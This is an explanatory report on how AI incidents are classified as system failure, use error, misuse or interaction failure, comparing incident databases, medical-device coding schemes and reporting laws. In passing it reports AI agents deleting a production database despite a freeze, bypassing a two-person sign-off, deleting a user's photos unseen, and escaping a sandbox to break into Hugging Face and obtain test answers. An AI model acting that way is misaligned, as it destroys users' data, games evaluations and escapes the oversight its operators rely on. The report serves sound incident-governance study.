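# Classifying AI incidents as system failure, use error or interaction failure

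## What the three classes mean and what depends on the label

Classifying an AI incident means deciding what kind of failure led to the harm. An investigator, a regulator or the editor of a public database asks whether the system malfunctioned, whether someone used it wrongly, or whether person and system each did roughly what they should have and the combination still led to harm. The practice is new. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, still called "AI incident" an "emerging term" in 2024, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Medical device regulators and manufacturers have sorted accidents in similar ways since the 1990s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

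### The terms, on one example

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm or, in some definitions, nearly did. The OECD counts only events that lead to harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built largely from news reports, also includes near misses and alleged harms. The AIAAIC repository includes potential harm too, but only from events that become public. Under all three definitions, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, an event can count as an incident before anyone has established its cause.

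An incident report is a filed or published account of an incident. One incident can have several reports, and these can give conflicting explanations of why it happened.

Suppose a bakery uses an AI assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. One night $9,000 leaves the bakery's account for flour that cost $900. The payment is the incident. The owner's complaint to the assistant's vendor and a story in the local paper are two reports of it. The examples that follow change only the cause of this harm.

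If the invoice shows $900 and the assistant reads it as $9,000, the incident is a system failure. This means the AI product, including its model, software, hardware and input data, did not do what its maker specified or what people could reasonably expect of it.

Suppose the assistant cannot read a smudged invoice and asks the clerk to type the amount, and the clerk adds an extra zero. This is a use error. A use error is an act or omission by a user acting in good faith that differs from what the maker intended or the user expected, and that a malfunction alone does not explain.

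Suppose the provider's rules require a second person to check every typed amount, but a clerk, alone and in a hurry, approves a mistyped figure under a colleague's login. This is misuse, which means deliberate use against the provider's stated purpose or rules. A clerk who forges an invoice to pay a friend also commits misuse, but misuse does not require bad intent.

In the last case, the supplier printed the wrong figure. The assistant reads it correctly and pays at midnight, as designed. The clerk follows the manual, but the screen lists the night's payments without amounts and has no button to hold a payment. This is an interaction failure, a breakdown between person and system in what the person could know, see, stop or undo. Neither the person's actions nor the system's behavior explains it alone.

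Those four verbs come from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 695 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC involving AI agents, systems that take actions towards a goal the user sets. Wang and colleagues found that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up at deployment, not only on the underlying model. The deployer, the person or organisation that puts the system into service, therefore matters as much to this class as the user does. Their definition of interaction failure is wider than the one above and covers any breakdown between person and agent that hurts the people using or encountering it. They include a case in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. On the narrower definition, that case is at least partly a system failure, because the agent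 disobeyed a clear instruction.

A critic could argue that the third class is unnecessary because a payment screen without amounts is a badly designed product, and so a system failure. Medical device practice would more likely treat the clerk's missed check as a use error that the interface provoked. Kaye and Crowley's *Medical Device Use-Safety* (2000), guidance written for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes hazardous use as failures "that occur during the interaction between the user and the device". FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which replaced that guidance, describes hazards from device failure, hazards from use, and an overlap where both contribute, but has no separate term for an interaction failure.

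That works well enough while a person acts at every step, because there is always an act to examine. Agents do many of those steps without a person. In one case that Wang and colleagues coded, a user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. Asking for a tidy desktop is not an error in any useful sense. A scheme without a class for interaction failures would attribute the case to the user or the model and would not record that the user could not see what the agent was doing.

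### From "user error" to "use error"

Accident investigators used to write "user error", "operator error" or "human error". In May 1995 William Hyman proposed "use error" instead in a guest editorial for a medical device trade magazine, "The Issue Is 'Use,' Not 'User,' Error". Regulators began using the term within a few years. FDA's *Draft Document on Proposal for Reporting of Use Errors with Medical Devices* (1999) invited comments on a text from the Global Harmonization Task Force, a group of regulators and manufacturers from the United States, Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia.

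The group's final guidance, the Global Harmonization Task Force's *Medical Devices Post Market Surveillance* (2006), explains that the new term was meant to avoid "blame on the operator or user or on the device" and to separate ordinary errors from conduct that no manufacturer could control. The Task Force defined a use error as an act or omission whose outcome differs from what the manufacturer intended or the operator expected, so an event can qualify even if nobody was careless.

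The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards, then tied the term to design. IEC's *Medical devices* (2007) opens with concern about use errors "caused by inadequate" usability, and it groups correct use and use errors together as "normal use". This grouping matters in practice because, if pressing the wrong button is normal use, the manufacturer has to expect it and design for it. The approach has lasted. The 2020 amendment, in AAMI's *Medical devices—Part 1* (2020), the American edition of the standard, made no fundamental change to the process. In May 2026, FDA issued further final guidance on the human factors evidence that manufacturers should submit before marketing a device. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the guidance asks manufacturers to weigh the complexity of the interface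 and the adequacy of existing risk controls.

The label "use error" means that the use went wrong, whether because of the interface, the training or the workload. The trade magazine Today's Medical Developments goes too far when it reads the change of word as a reversal of blame that makes the device responsible for the user's mistake. The Global Harmonization Task Force's list of potential use errors includes a technician who carries an oxygen tank into an MRI room past large orange warning labels. The Task Force introduced the list as events that occur despite proper instructions and proper design, at least by the manufacturer's own analysis.

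The term "use error" has not fully replaced "user error", nor has it ended the habit of blaming the user. *Don't Blame the User*, a text on usability testing, describes observers' natural tendency to blame the person who makes a use error, a tendency that grows when the observer has a financial or emotional stake in the device. US rules on reporting device accidents still use the phrase "user error", according to a summary in a legal note on Mondaq.

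### Cause, harm and blame

Reports often fail to separate what caused an event, what harm followed, and who is to blame. In the bakery, the harm is an overpayment of $8,100 whatever the cause. The cause also doesn't determine who is to blame. If the clerk typed the extra zero, the cause is a use error, but the owner might reasonably blame the vendor for a form that accepts ten times the usual amount without a warning, or themselves for not training the clerk.

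Researchers classify causes and harms under separate schemes, a distinction that Sidhu and colleagues draw throughout their review. Wang and colleagues add that errors, harms, risks and functional failures are different units, so a count of one cannot substitute for a count of another. Laws separate cause and harm less consistently. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by a list of harms, such as death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, lists a kind of conduct alongside harms. Under that law, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, counts as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt.

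Cause and blame are harder to separate, because the people who know most about the cause often have something to lose. In 2025 an Amazon coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, not AI. Calling an incident user error assigns both cause and blame. Without some protection, an honest description of the cause can also be an admission of fault. The Global Harmonization Task Force tried to separate the two through its reporting procedure. Under its guidance, filing a report is not an admission of liability, nor even a conclusion that the device contributed to the event, and regulators may let reporters leave out the name of the hospital or user.

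### What depends on the label

The label most immediately affects the choice of fix. Kaye and Crowley describe two ways to address hazards that arise in use: change the interface, including its controls, displays, logic and labels, or change what users can do, by training them or limiting the device to qualified people. A system failure calls for work on the product itself. In the bakery, the fix for a misread invoice is to retrain the model, for a stray zero to check typed amounts, and for a borrowed login to tighten access or suspend the account. The midnight payment needs a screen that shows amounts and a way to hold them. The wrong label can direct effort to a fix that would not have prevented the incident, as a better reading model would not have stopped payment of the supplier's misprinted figure.

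The label can also determine whether anyone outside the company learns of the event. Under the Task Force's guidance, a manufacturer's duty to report depends on the cause as well as the harm. "Abnormal use" in the table is the medical device term for a deliberate act or omission that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control through interface design. The Task Force's wording was looser.

| Cause the manufacturer records | Death or serious injury | No serious injury, but a repeat could cause one |
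|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Report | Report, unless an exemption applies |
| Use error | Report | No report, unless the trend or pattern changes or the manufacturer starts corrective action |
| Abnormal use | No report under this procedure | No report under this procedure |

Suppose an infusion pump stops delivering fluid and a nurse notices in time. If the pump broke, the manufacturer should report the event to the regulator. If the nurse entered the wrong sequence, the manufacturer may keep the event in its own files with a written justification instead of reporting it. If someone deliberately disabled the alarm, the manufacturer need not report the event at all, even if the patient had died. A manufacturer that would rather not report therefore has a reason to prefer some labels over others.

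The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the middle row while the proposal was still under discussion, calling it "a significant weakening of current standards", according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *GHTF Proposal On Reporting "Use Errors" Hurts Safety*. FDA's own reason for wanting such events reported is a good argument for the objection. According to Mondaq, FDA wants the reports because user errors can reveal problems with labelling, the interface or other parts of the design. A near miss would reveal those problems just as well as a death. The argument for the rule is mostly that people press wrong buttons so often that reporting every case would produce too many reports, and the exception for changing trends recovers part of the information that would otherwise be lost.

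Reporting rules then affect the statistics. Suppose a device has 100 malfunctions and 100 use errors in a year. In each group, ten events cause serious injury and the other 90 could do so if they happened again. With no exemptions and no change in trend, a manufacturer that follows the table reports all 100 malfunctions but only the ten use errors that caused serious injury. Use errors are half of the events but only 10 of the 110 reports, or about 9%, so the database understates their share of the device's problems.

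Patterson and North (2006) recount that Peter Carstensen, an FDA systems engineer, told a conference in June 2005 that more than a third of device incidents involve use error and more than half of recalls for design problems involve the user interface. These numbers prompted FDA to strengthen its human factors requirements for manufacturers. The Global Harmonization Task Force, citing older studies, put errors in use at 60 to 70% of device accidents. The two estimates of use error need not conflict, because they come from different data and an incident can involve a use error without being caused by it.

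### Three meanings of "misuse"

The word "misuse" causes confusion in this field because three literatures use it differently. In AI safety, it usually means malicious use, such as using a system for fraud, hacking or weapons. In research on automation, following a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, it means overreliance, which is trusting a system more, or checking it less, than its performance warrants. In product regulation, it means use outside the intended purpose or against the instructions, often without ill intent.

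Different sources can therefore give the same conduct different names. The Global Harmonization Task Force gives the example of an operator who misses a dangerous rise in heart rate, partly from relying too much on the alarm. The Task Force called this a use error, while Parasuraman and Riley would call it misuse. In the AI safety sense, it is neither malicious nor misuse.

Definitions also vary within product regulation. The Task Force counted "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a kind of use error, but moved it to abnormal use once the manufacturer had warned against it and exhausted all other reasonable controls. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, explains that ISO 14971, the risk management standard, covers foreseeable abnormal use, while the IEC's usability standard does not. The meaning of abnormal use has also narrowed. In 2006 it covered any conduct beyond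 the manufacturer's reasonable control, and the Task Force's examples included an inexperienced physician who perforates a heart while placing a pacemaker lead. The IEC's 2007 edition required an "intentional" act or omission, and IEC's *Medical devices* (2015) required a "conscious, intentional" one. The physician's slip would not obviously qualify under the later wording, though a decision to let an unqualified person operate might.

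Here misuse means deliberate use against the provider's stated purpose or rules, malicious or not. It belongs on the use side of the classification but is distinct from use error, and a coder who has evidence of malice should record that separately. Overreliance is labelled as overreliance, not misuse. Misuse is broader than abnormal use because it includes deliberate rule-breaking that a better interface could have prevented, like the borrowed login in the bakery. Anyone combining counts of "misuse" from different sources should first check how each source defines the term, since one count may cover frauds and another may cover people who trusted an alarm.

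## Choosing the categories: what existing schemes record about cause

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The OECD has published a reporting form with its own list of causes, and medical device regulators maintain a much more detailed set of codes. None of these has a category that matches interaction failure as defined above, so such incidents fall under different headings in different schemes.

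### Technical causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records the most detail about why an AI system failed. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, describes its three lists of tags. The first list covers what the system was for, such as translation. The second covers how its makers built it, and the third covers the technical cause of the failure, such as "limited training data". Annotators can add new tags, and they mark each tag they apply as "known" or "potential" depending on how sure they are.

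News reports rarely describe a system's engineering, so annotators infer the cause in steps. They identify the system's goal from the report and look up other incidents with the same goal. They use those incidents and their own expertise to infer the system's likely method, then use the goal and method to infer a likely cause. In the worked example, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic, Facebook translated it as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotators drew on two other translation incidents to infer that the likely causes were limited training data and "distributional bias", a skew in the data the system learned from. This approach risks spreading a mistaken label from one incident to similar ones.

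In the first trial, expert annotators applied the scheme to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes. Across the lists of goals, methods and causes, 51% of the labels were only "potential", meaning the annotators could not confirm them. Goals are nearly always known, so the share was probably higher for methods and causes. If every goal label was "known", it was about 61%.

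The scheme also covers only technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor left human factors to future work. In the translation case, the police acted on a machine translation without establishing what the man had written, and the scheme has no tag for that. An interaction failure would get either no cause or a technical cause that does not explain it.

### AI, human or organisation

The MIT causal taxonomy is much simpler, with three fields of three values each. It was designed to sort descriptions of AI risks, and databases now apply it to incidents too. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives current counts for 988 incidents.

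| Field | Values and number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity (the main cause) | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

The timing field barely distinguishes incidents, since 97% have the same value. The entity field is more useful, but "human" covers both a developer who chose poor training data and a user who used the system improperly, so it cannot isolate use error. The "intentional" label does not identify misuse either. 416 incidents are intentional and only 289 have a main cause other than AI, so at least 127 are labelled both "AI" and "intentional". The definition of intent allows this because it includes a system that someone programmed to deceive.

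On these labels, AI is the main cause of 71% of incidents. By contrast, *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025) found technical causes in 12% of the 202 privacy and ethics incidents it examined, which came from the AIAAIC repository and dated from 2023 and 2024. It found organisational causes in 58%, human causes in 34%, developers' decisions in 5% and governmental causes in 4%. The figures add up to more than 100% because an incident could have several causes.

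Much of the gap comes from the choice of incidents, because privacy cases often begin with a company using people's data without proper consent. The categories also contribute, because the MIT scheme has no value for an organisation and a coder has to record a company's decision as "human", "AI" or the rarely used "other".

The 34% for human causes is not a rate of use error either, because it includes deliberate abuse of AI tools, dishonest employees, public distrust of AI and over-trusting AI. In one over-trusting case, a facial recognition system misidentified a woman as a banned shoplifter, and staff told her to leave even though she showed three forms of photo identification. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* uses this one incident to illustrate three causes: over-trusting AI, technical error and possible bias.

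The study records responsibility in a separate field from cause, with seven kinds of responsible entity. At a smart home security company, for instance, employees downloaded customers' private videos. The cause was an internal threat from employees, but the researchers also held the company partly responsible because it had not restricted access. A classifier who wants to keep cause and blame apart could also use separate fields.

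### Oversight, overreliance and human error

Interaction failures turn on what a person could know, see, stop or undo, and some schemes record part of that. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has a taxonomy that mainly describes harm. Its first edition included some causes, such as "robustness failure", according to Pittaras and McGregor. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which cover the second edition, show no field for cause. They do show how autonomously the system was operating:

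- Level 1: the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight.
- Level 2: the system acts, while a person watches and can override it in real time.
- Level 3: the system makes suggestions, and a person chooses whether to follow them.

These levels describe how people and the system were supposed to work together, which a coder can often establish from a news report. They do not record whether the oversight worked. If a person was watching a screen that left out a crucial fact, a coder could choose level 2 because someone was watching, or level 1 because nobody was in a position to intervene.

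The MIT project's second taxonomy sorts incidents into seven domains. One is called "human-computer interaction", but its definitions fit interaction failures poorly. One subdomain covers overreliance and unsafe use, including emotional dependence on a chatbot. The other covers loss of human agency, as when people hand key decisions to AI. An incident in which someone trusted the system too much belongs in this domain, but one in which they would have checked it if they had the means does not clearly belong anywhere.

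Few incidents are classified under human-computer interaction. The five largest domains account for 948 of the 988 incidents, so if each incident has one domain, at most 40 (about 4%) remain for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm together. Interaction failures could still be more common than this, because coders may put some of them in other domains. When someone acts on a chatbot's false answer, for example, the coder has to choose between "misinformation" and "overreliance", and "misinformation" fits at least as well.

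The OECD's form offers the most explicit choices about the person's part. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started from 88 possible criteria in four existing schemes and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. One of the mandatory criteria asks how the AI system relates to the incident. The person reporting can tick any number of these answers, or write in another:

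| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output was the primary reason |
| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary role |
| Failure to act | The system missed something it should have handled |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A user depended on the system too much, or someone misused it |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake |
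| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system worked as intended but broke the law |

Optional criteria record whether the incident involved wrongful use, the training data, the model or several AI systems interacting, and how autonomous the system was. No criterion covers a breakdown between a system and a person.

The main weakness here is the fourth answer, which covers both a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion and an official who uses facial recognition to spy on people. Only the free text distinguishes the two. The list also mixes how much the system contributed ("direct cause" and "contributing factor") with what kind of failure occurred ("human error"). Ticking several boxes gets around this but makes the counts harder to interpret.

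Interaction failures may be classified as user error, as an example of user error from Perset and colleagues shows. A self-driving car detects a collision and starts to change lanes, but the driver, unaware of the collision, stops the lane change. If the car gave a clear warning and the driver missed it, user error is a fair description. If the car gave no sign of why it was changing lanes, the driver acted sensibly on what they could see, and the case is an interaction failure.

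Perset and colleagues published a form but no coded incidents. At the time, the summary of fields in the OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor listed harm type, severity and industry, but not cause. Coverage is also incomplete elsewhere. The MIT labels cover 988 incidents, while CSET's chart of sectors has 268 entries, which suggests that CSET has coded no more than about that many. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies to the whole collection.

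According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template for serious incidents uses open questions, including "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. Reporters therefore don't have to commit to a cause early, but the first question could lead them to name a fault in the system even if there was none.

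### Recording the problem and the cause separately

Medical device reports have separate fields for what someone observed and what an investigation later concluded. The codes for these fields come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which built on the Global Harmonization Task Force's guidance. They fall into seven groups: one for the observed problem, one for the component, two for effects on health, and three for the investigation's methods, findings and conclusion. According to MedTech Europe's *International nomenclature implementation in European incident reporting with medical devices*, manufacturers must use the codes on the European incident form, and the problem codes have been compulsory since January 2020. The FDA uses the same seven groups for device reports in the United States.

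In its guide to choosing the codes, IMDRF (2026) asks for at least one code from each group in every report. The problem code should be factual, not speculative. If the investigation changes the explanation, the manufacturer updates the conclusion, but the problem code must still reflect what people observed at the time. A manufacturer that knows almost nothing can still file a complete report, using codes such as "Conclusion Not Yet Available". The final report cannot use that code, but it can use "Cause Not Established".

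In one of the guide's examples, a patient's hip implant broke in a fall during intensive sport. The problem code is "Break". The manufacturer found nothing wrong with production and noted that the instructions ruled out sport, so the conclusion is "Failure to Follow Instructions". A reader needs both, because the conclusion omits what happened to the implant and the problem code alone would probably suggest a defect. Even the full record does not show whether the patient knew about the instruction, so a reader cannot tell use error from misuse.

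The guide also codes an AI incident in which software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays missed a case in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ended up in intensive care. It codes the problem as a false negative result and the finding as a problem with the AI's training or validation. The conclusion traces the cause to that process, because the training data had too few elderly patients with other illnesses. This is a clear system failure, and the codes describe it well.

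These codes handle interaction failures less well. In another example, hospital staff reported that a patient monitor had shown a visual alarm but made no sound. The manufacturer tested the monitor and found that it met its specifications. The report's codes are "No Audible Alarm" for the problem, "Device Problem Excluded" for the finding and "Cause Not Established" for the conclusion. That conclusion is accurate if nobody knows more. But when a device works as specified and its users still miss something, the cause may be an interaction failure, so an analyst looking for such cases should read the reports under "Cause Not Established" instead of discarding them.

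Amoore (2014), in *A Structured Approach for Investigating the Causes of Medical Device Adverse Events*, criticised an earlier set of device codes from the International Organization for Standardization for classing maintenance and procurement problems as "use error". This makes some sense from a manufacturer's point of view, since the device has left the factory and is in use, but it is misleading for a hospital. In one of Amoore's cases, a defibrillator switched itself off during a resuscitation because nobody had regularly checked its five-year-old battery. The person operating it had done nothing wrong. Amoore put such cases in a third group, "infrastructure", alongside "device" and "operator".

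The objection also applies to AI, where a deployer chooses the product, sets its permissions and decides who monitors it. The OECD's "operator error" covers incorrect configuration and inadequate monitoring as well as a lack of skill, so it can hide the same difference. A separate code for the deployer's decisions would keep them out of the count of users' mistakes. The coder still has to show that the decision contributed to the incident. In another of IMDRF's examples, a powered wheelchair rolled into a road, and a technician found that its brakes were overdue for maintenance. The guide leaves the missed maintenance uncoded because it was not directly related to the root cause.

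Amoore's three groups do not include interaction failure, but they can record its parts. A nurse set a syringe pump to give a newborn 0.1 millilitres of diamorphine an hour but did not start it yet. When the pump sounded an alarm, the nurse stretched to silence it and pressed a neighbouring button that added 10 millilitres an hour to the rate. That button also silenced the alarm, so the nurse had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the baby received about 100 times the prescribed rate. Amoore recorded the closely spaced controls under device, the layout of the equipment under infrastructure, and the wrong setting and a missed check under operator. These entries are useful, but a search of the database for an interaction category would not find the case.

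### One incident under every scheme

How the bakery's midnight payment is coded depends heavily on the form used. The assistant paid a misprinted invoice, as it was designed to, and the clerk could neither see the amount nor hold the payment. The codings below are plausible, but another coder could defend different choices in several rows. The medical schemes apply only by analogy.

| Scheme | Likely coding | What it records about the screen |
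|---|---|---|
| The classes used here | Interaction failure | No amounts to see, no way to stop a payment |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: paying invoices. No technical cause fits | Nothing |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, or human if the coder goes back to the misprint; unintentional; after deployment | Nothing |
| MIT domains | Human-computer interaction, or AI system failures | At most, a loss of human control |
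| CSET | Financial loss; autonomy level 1 | Only that nobody was overseeing the payment |
| OECD criteria | Contributing factor; perhaps human error by the operator | Nothing, unless the reporter adds it in free text |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* | Organisational cause: no fail-safe measures. Responsible: the bakery, the vendor or both | A missing safeguard |
| IMDRF codes | Problem: overpayment. Conclusion: device design, or cause not established | A design fault, if the investigator looks for one |
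| Amoore's groups | Device: ergonomics | Poor design of the display and controls |

The same payment counts as an AI failure, an operator error, an organisational failing or a design fault, depending on the form. The choice of scheme matters most when neither the person nor the system plainly failed. The schemes would differ much less on the misread invoice from the earlier example, which would get a technical tag in the first scheme, "AI" in the second, "direct cause" on the OECD form and a software fault in the device codes.

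### Exclusive or overlapping, few or many

Anyone who writes a new scheme, or adapts one of these, has to decide whether an incident can have more than one cause. If each incident can have only one, the shares add up to 100% and are easy to compare from year to year. But a coder who must choose between "AI" and "human" for the shoplifting case can record only the false match or the staff's trust in it, not both.

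Overlapping categories let coders record more than one cause per incident, which is closer to how incidents happen. Amoore found 1,619 causes in a database of 1,404 incidents. However, the totals depend on how thoroughly coders look for causes, and the percentages depend on whether the analyst divides by incidents or by assignments to categories. In the 2025 study, organisational causes appeared in 58% of incidents but made up 51% of the 229 assignments to its five groups. A compromise is to allow several codes and put the most relevant first, as IMDRF recommends, though regulators differ on the details.

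The number of categories involves a similar trade-off. With a few broad categories, coders need less evidence and have fewer boundaries to argue over, but the result may be too coarse to suggest a fix. A reader cannot tell from the label "human" whether to retrain users or redesign a form. A long list can make that distinction if the evidence exists. Wang and colleagues, for example, divide interaction failures alone into 12 modes. But public reports often lack the necessary detail, as the large share of "potential" labels in the Goals, Methods and Failures trial showed. Language models can quickly suggest causes from incident reports, which makes a long list easier to apply but does not supply missing facts.

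Long lists also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods written before transformers, the design behind today's language models. Revising the list fixes that but makes old and new counts harder to compare. Even the well-established device codes keep changing. IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology* (2026) lists 43 changes to the problem codes in a single update.

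The device codes avoid part of this trade-off with a hierarchy. Coders choose the most specific term that the evidence supports and use its broader parent when they know less, so an analyst can still add up reports with different levels of detail. The same approach would work for AI incidents. The top level could hold system failure, use error, misuse and interaction failure, with the deployer's decisions recorded alongside them. "Limited training data" could sit under system failure, and "no way to hold a payment" under interaction failure. The top level also needs a "cause not established" value, because otherwise coders will have to guess, and their guesses will look the same in the totals as findings from a full investigation.

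## Deciding what to report and collecting the evidence

Coders can only classify incidents that someone has reported. For AI, as for medical devices, the duty to report often depends on the cause. Most AI reporting duties are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The equivalent US regulation for medical devices dates from 1995 and also covers devices that contain AI.

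### What companies have to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, and some safety components of products such as lifts. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

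The EU AI Act does not define "incident" on its own. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or as described in the technical documentation. To test causation, the Commission asks whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. Software can cause harm indirectly through a person's decision, as when it misreads a scan and a physician relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment. But the Commission excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users".

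Suppose an AI system controls the doors of a lift, and a closing door puts a passenger in hospital. If the system failed to detect the passenger, the provider has to report a malfunction. If a technician entered the wrong door speed, the provider can call the error unexpected and report nothing. If an operator closed the doors remotely, using a screen that did not show whether the doorway was clear, the provider has to report the incident only if it should have expected an operator to do that. The provider makes this judgment before any authority has seen the evidence. An error stops being unexpected after it has happened a few times, but a provider that keeps no record of minor errors can treat each one as the first.

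*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of infrastructure. A provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect for some time. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in another chapter, so the delay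 does not cover it. However, the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and without those rules it is hard to say who has to report.

Article 55 sets a separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission published a reporting template for it in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) points out that the code tells providers to consider near misses when they reassess their risks, although the Act never mentions them.

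*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) has four triggers for reporting. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is the deceptive model described earlier. No trigger mentions a user's mistake. The law also excludes from catastrophic risk any harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not "materially contribute". An AI agent is a model combined with other software, so the developer may have to work out much of what caused the harm before it knows whether the law applies. It then has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments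 in Accountable AI*.

Medical device rules take more account of the user's role in an incident. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that user error can be a factor in a reportable event, as can malfunction and poor design or labelling. A manufacturer therefore cannot leave out a death just because a nurse made a mistake. But the rule for near misses covers only malfunctions, so a user's mistake that hurt nobody is easier to leave out.

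The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines an incident to include "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer. Of these rules, it comes closest to covering interaction failures, because it includes errors that the design led the person to make. AI medical devices stay under this regulation for most purposes, since Article 73 requires separate reports about them only for breaches of fundamental rights. A use error caused by a confusing screen on an infusion pump therefore counts as an incident under the regulation, while one caused by an equally confusing screen in a lift's control room might not count under the draft guidance.

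| Rule | Does a user's mistake count? | Does an event without harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Only if the provider should have expected it, under the draft guidance | No |
| California SB 53 | No trigger mentions it | Only certain deception by the model |
| US medical device reporting | Yes, as a factor in a death or serious injury | Yes, for dangerous malfunctions |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes, if the device's ergonomics led to it | The definition of "incident" does not require harm |

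None of these rules would require a report on the bakery's midnight payment, because the invoice-paying assistant is not a medical device, is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, and did only $8,100 of damage.

### What these thresholds leave out

A reporting rule that covers only malfunctions would skew the statistics even more than the device guidance described earlier, because use errors and interaction failures would never enter the database. Nobody could recover them later by coding the reports more carefully.

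Requiring harm before an event is reported excludes a different set of events. Babic and colleagues describe two reports about software that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely. In both, the software failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient was seriously harmed, but the same failure could kill someone if it happened again. The reports exist because US rules cover dangerous malfunctions even when no one is seriously harmed. Under a rule that required harm, the failure might not have been reported until a patient died.

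Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that SB 53 may not have required a report of the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Nobody was injured, so only SB 53's deception trigger could have applied. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available, and even less clear that the event showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

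Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone until after an investigation. If the duty to report depends on that finding, the incidents that most need investigating may never reach a regulator.

Whether EU law covered the breach is also debatable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare article by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), treats it as reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points to a possible gap, because Article 55 applies once a model is on the market and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible had never been released. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach anyway. It also filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although Hennis found no harm there that clearly met the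 Act's definition. The code of practice may have made reporting easier, because its signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

The European Commission makes a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold, arguing that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. Arnold and Llerena reply that a law can cover more events if each report takes little work. But short reports are hard to classify. SB 53 requires little more than a date and a summary, which would rarely be enough to tell a system failure from an interaction failure. A short notice followed by a full report on request, which Arnold and Llerena suggest for urgent cases, would avoid much of this problem.

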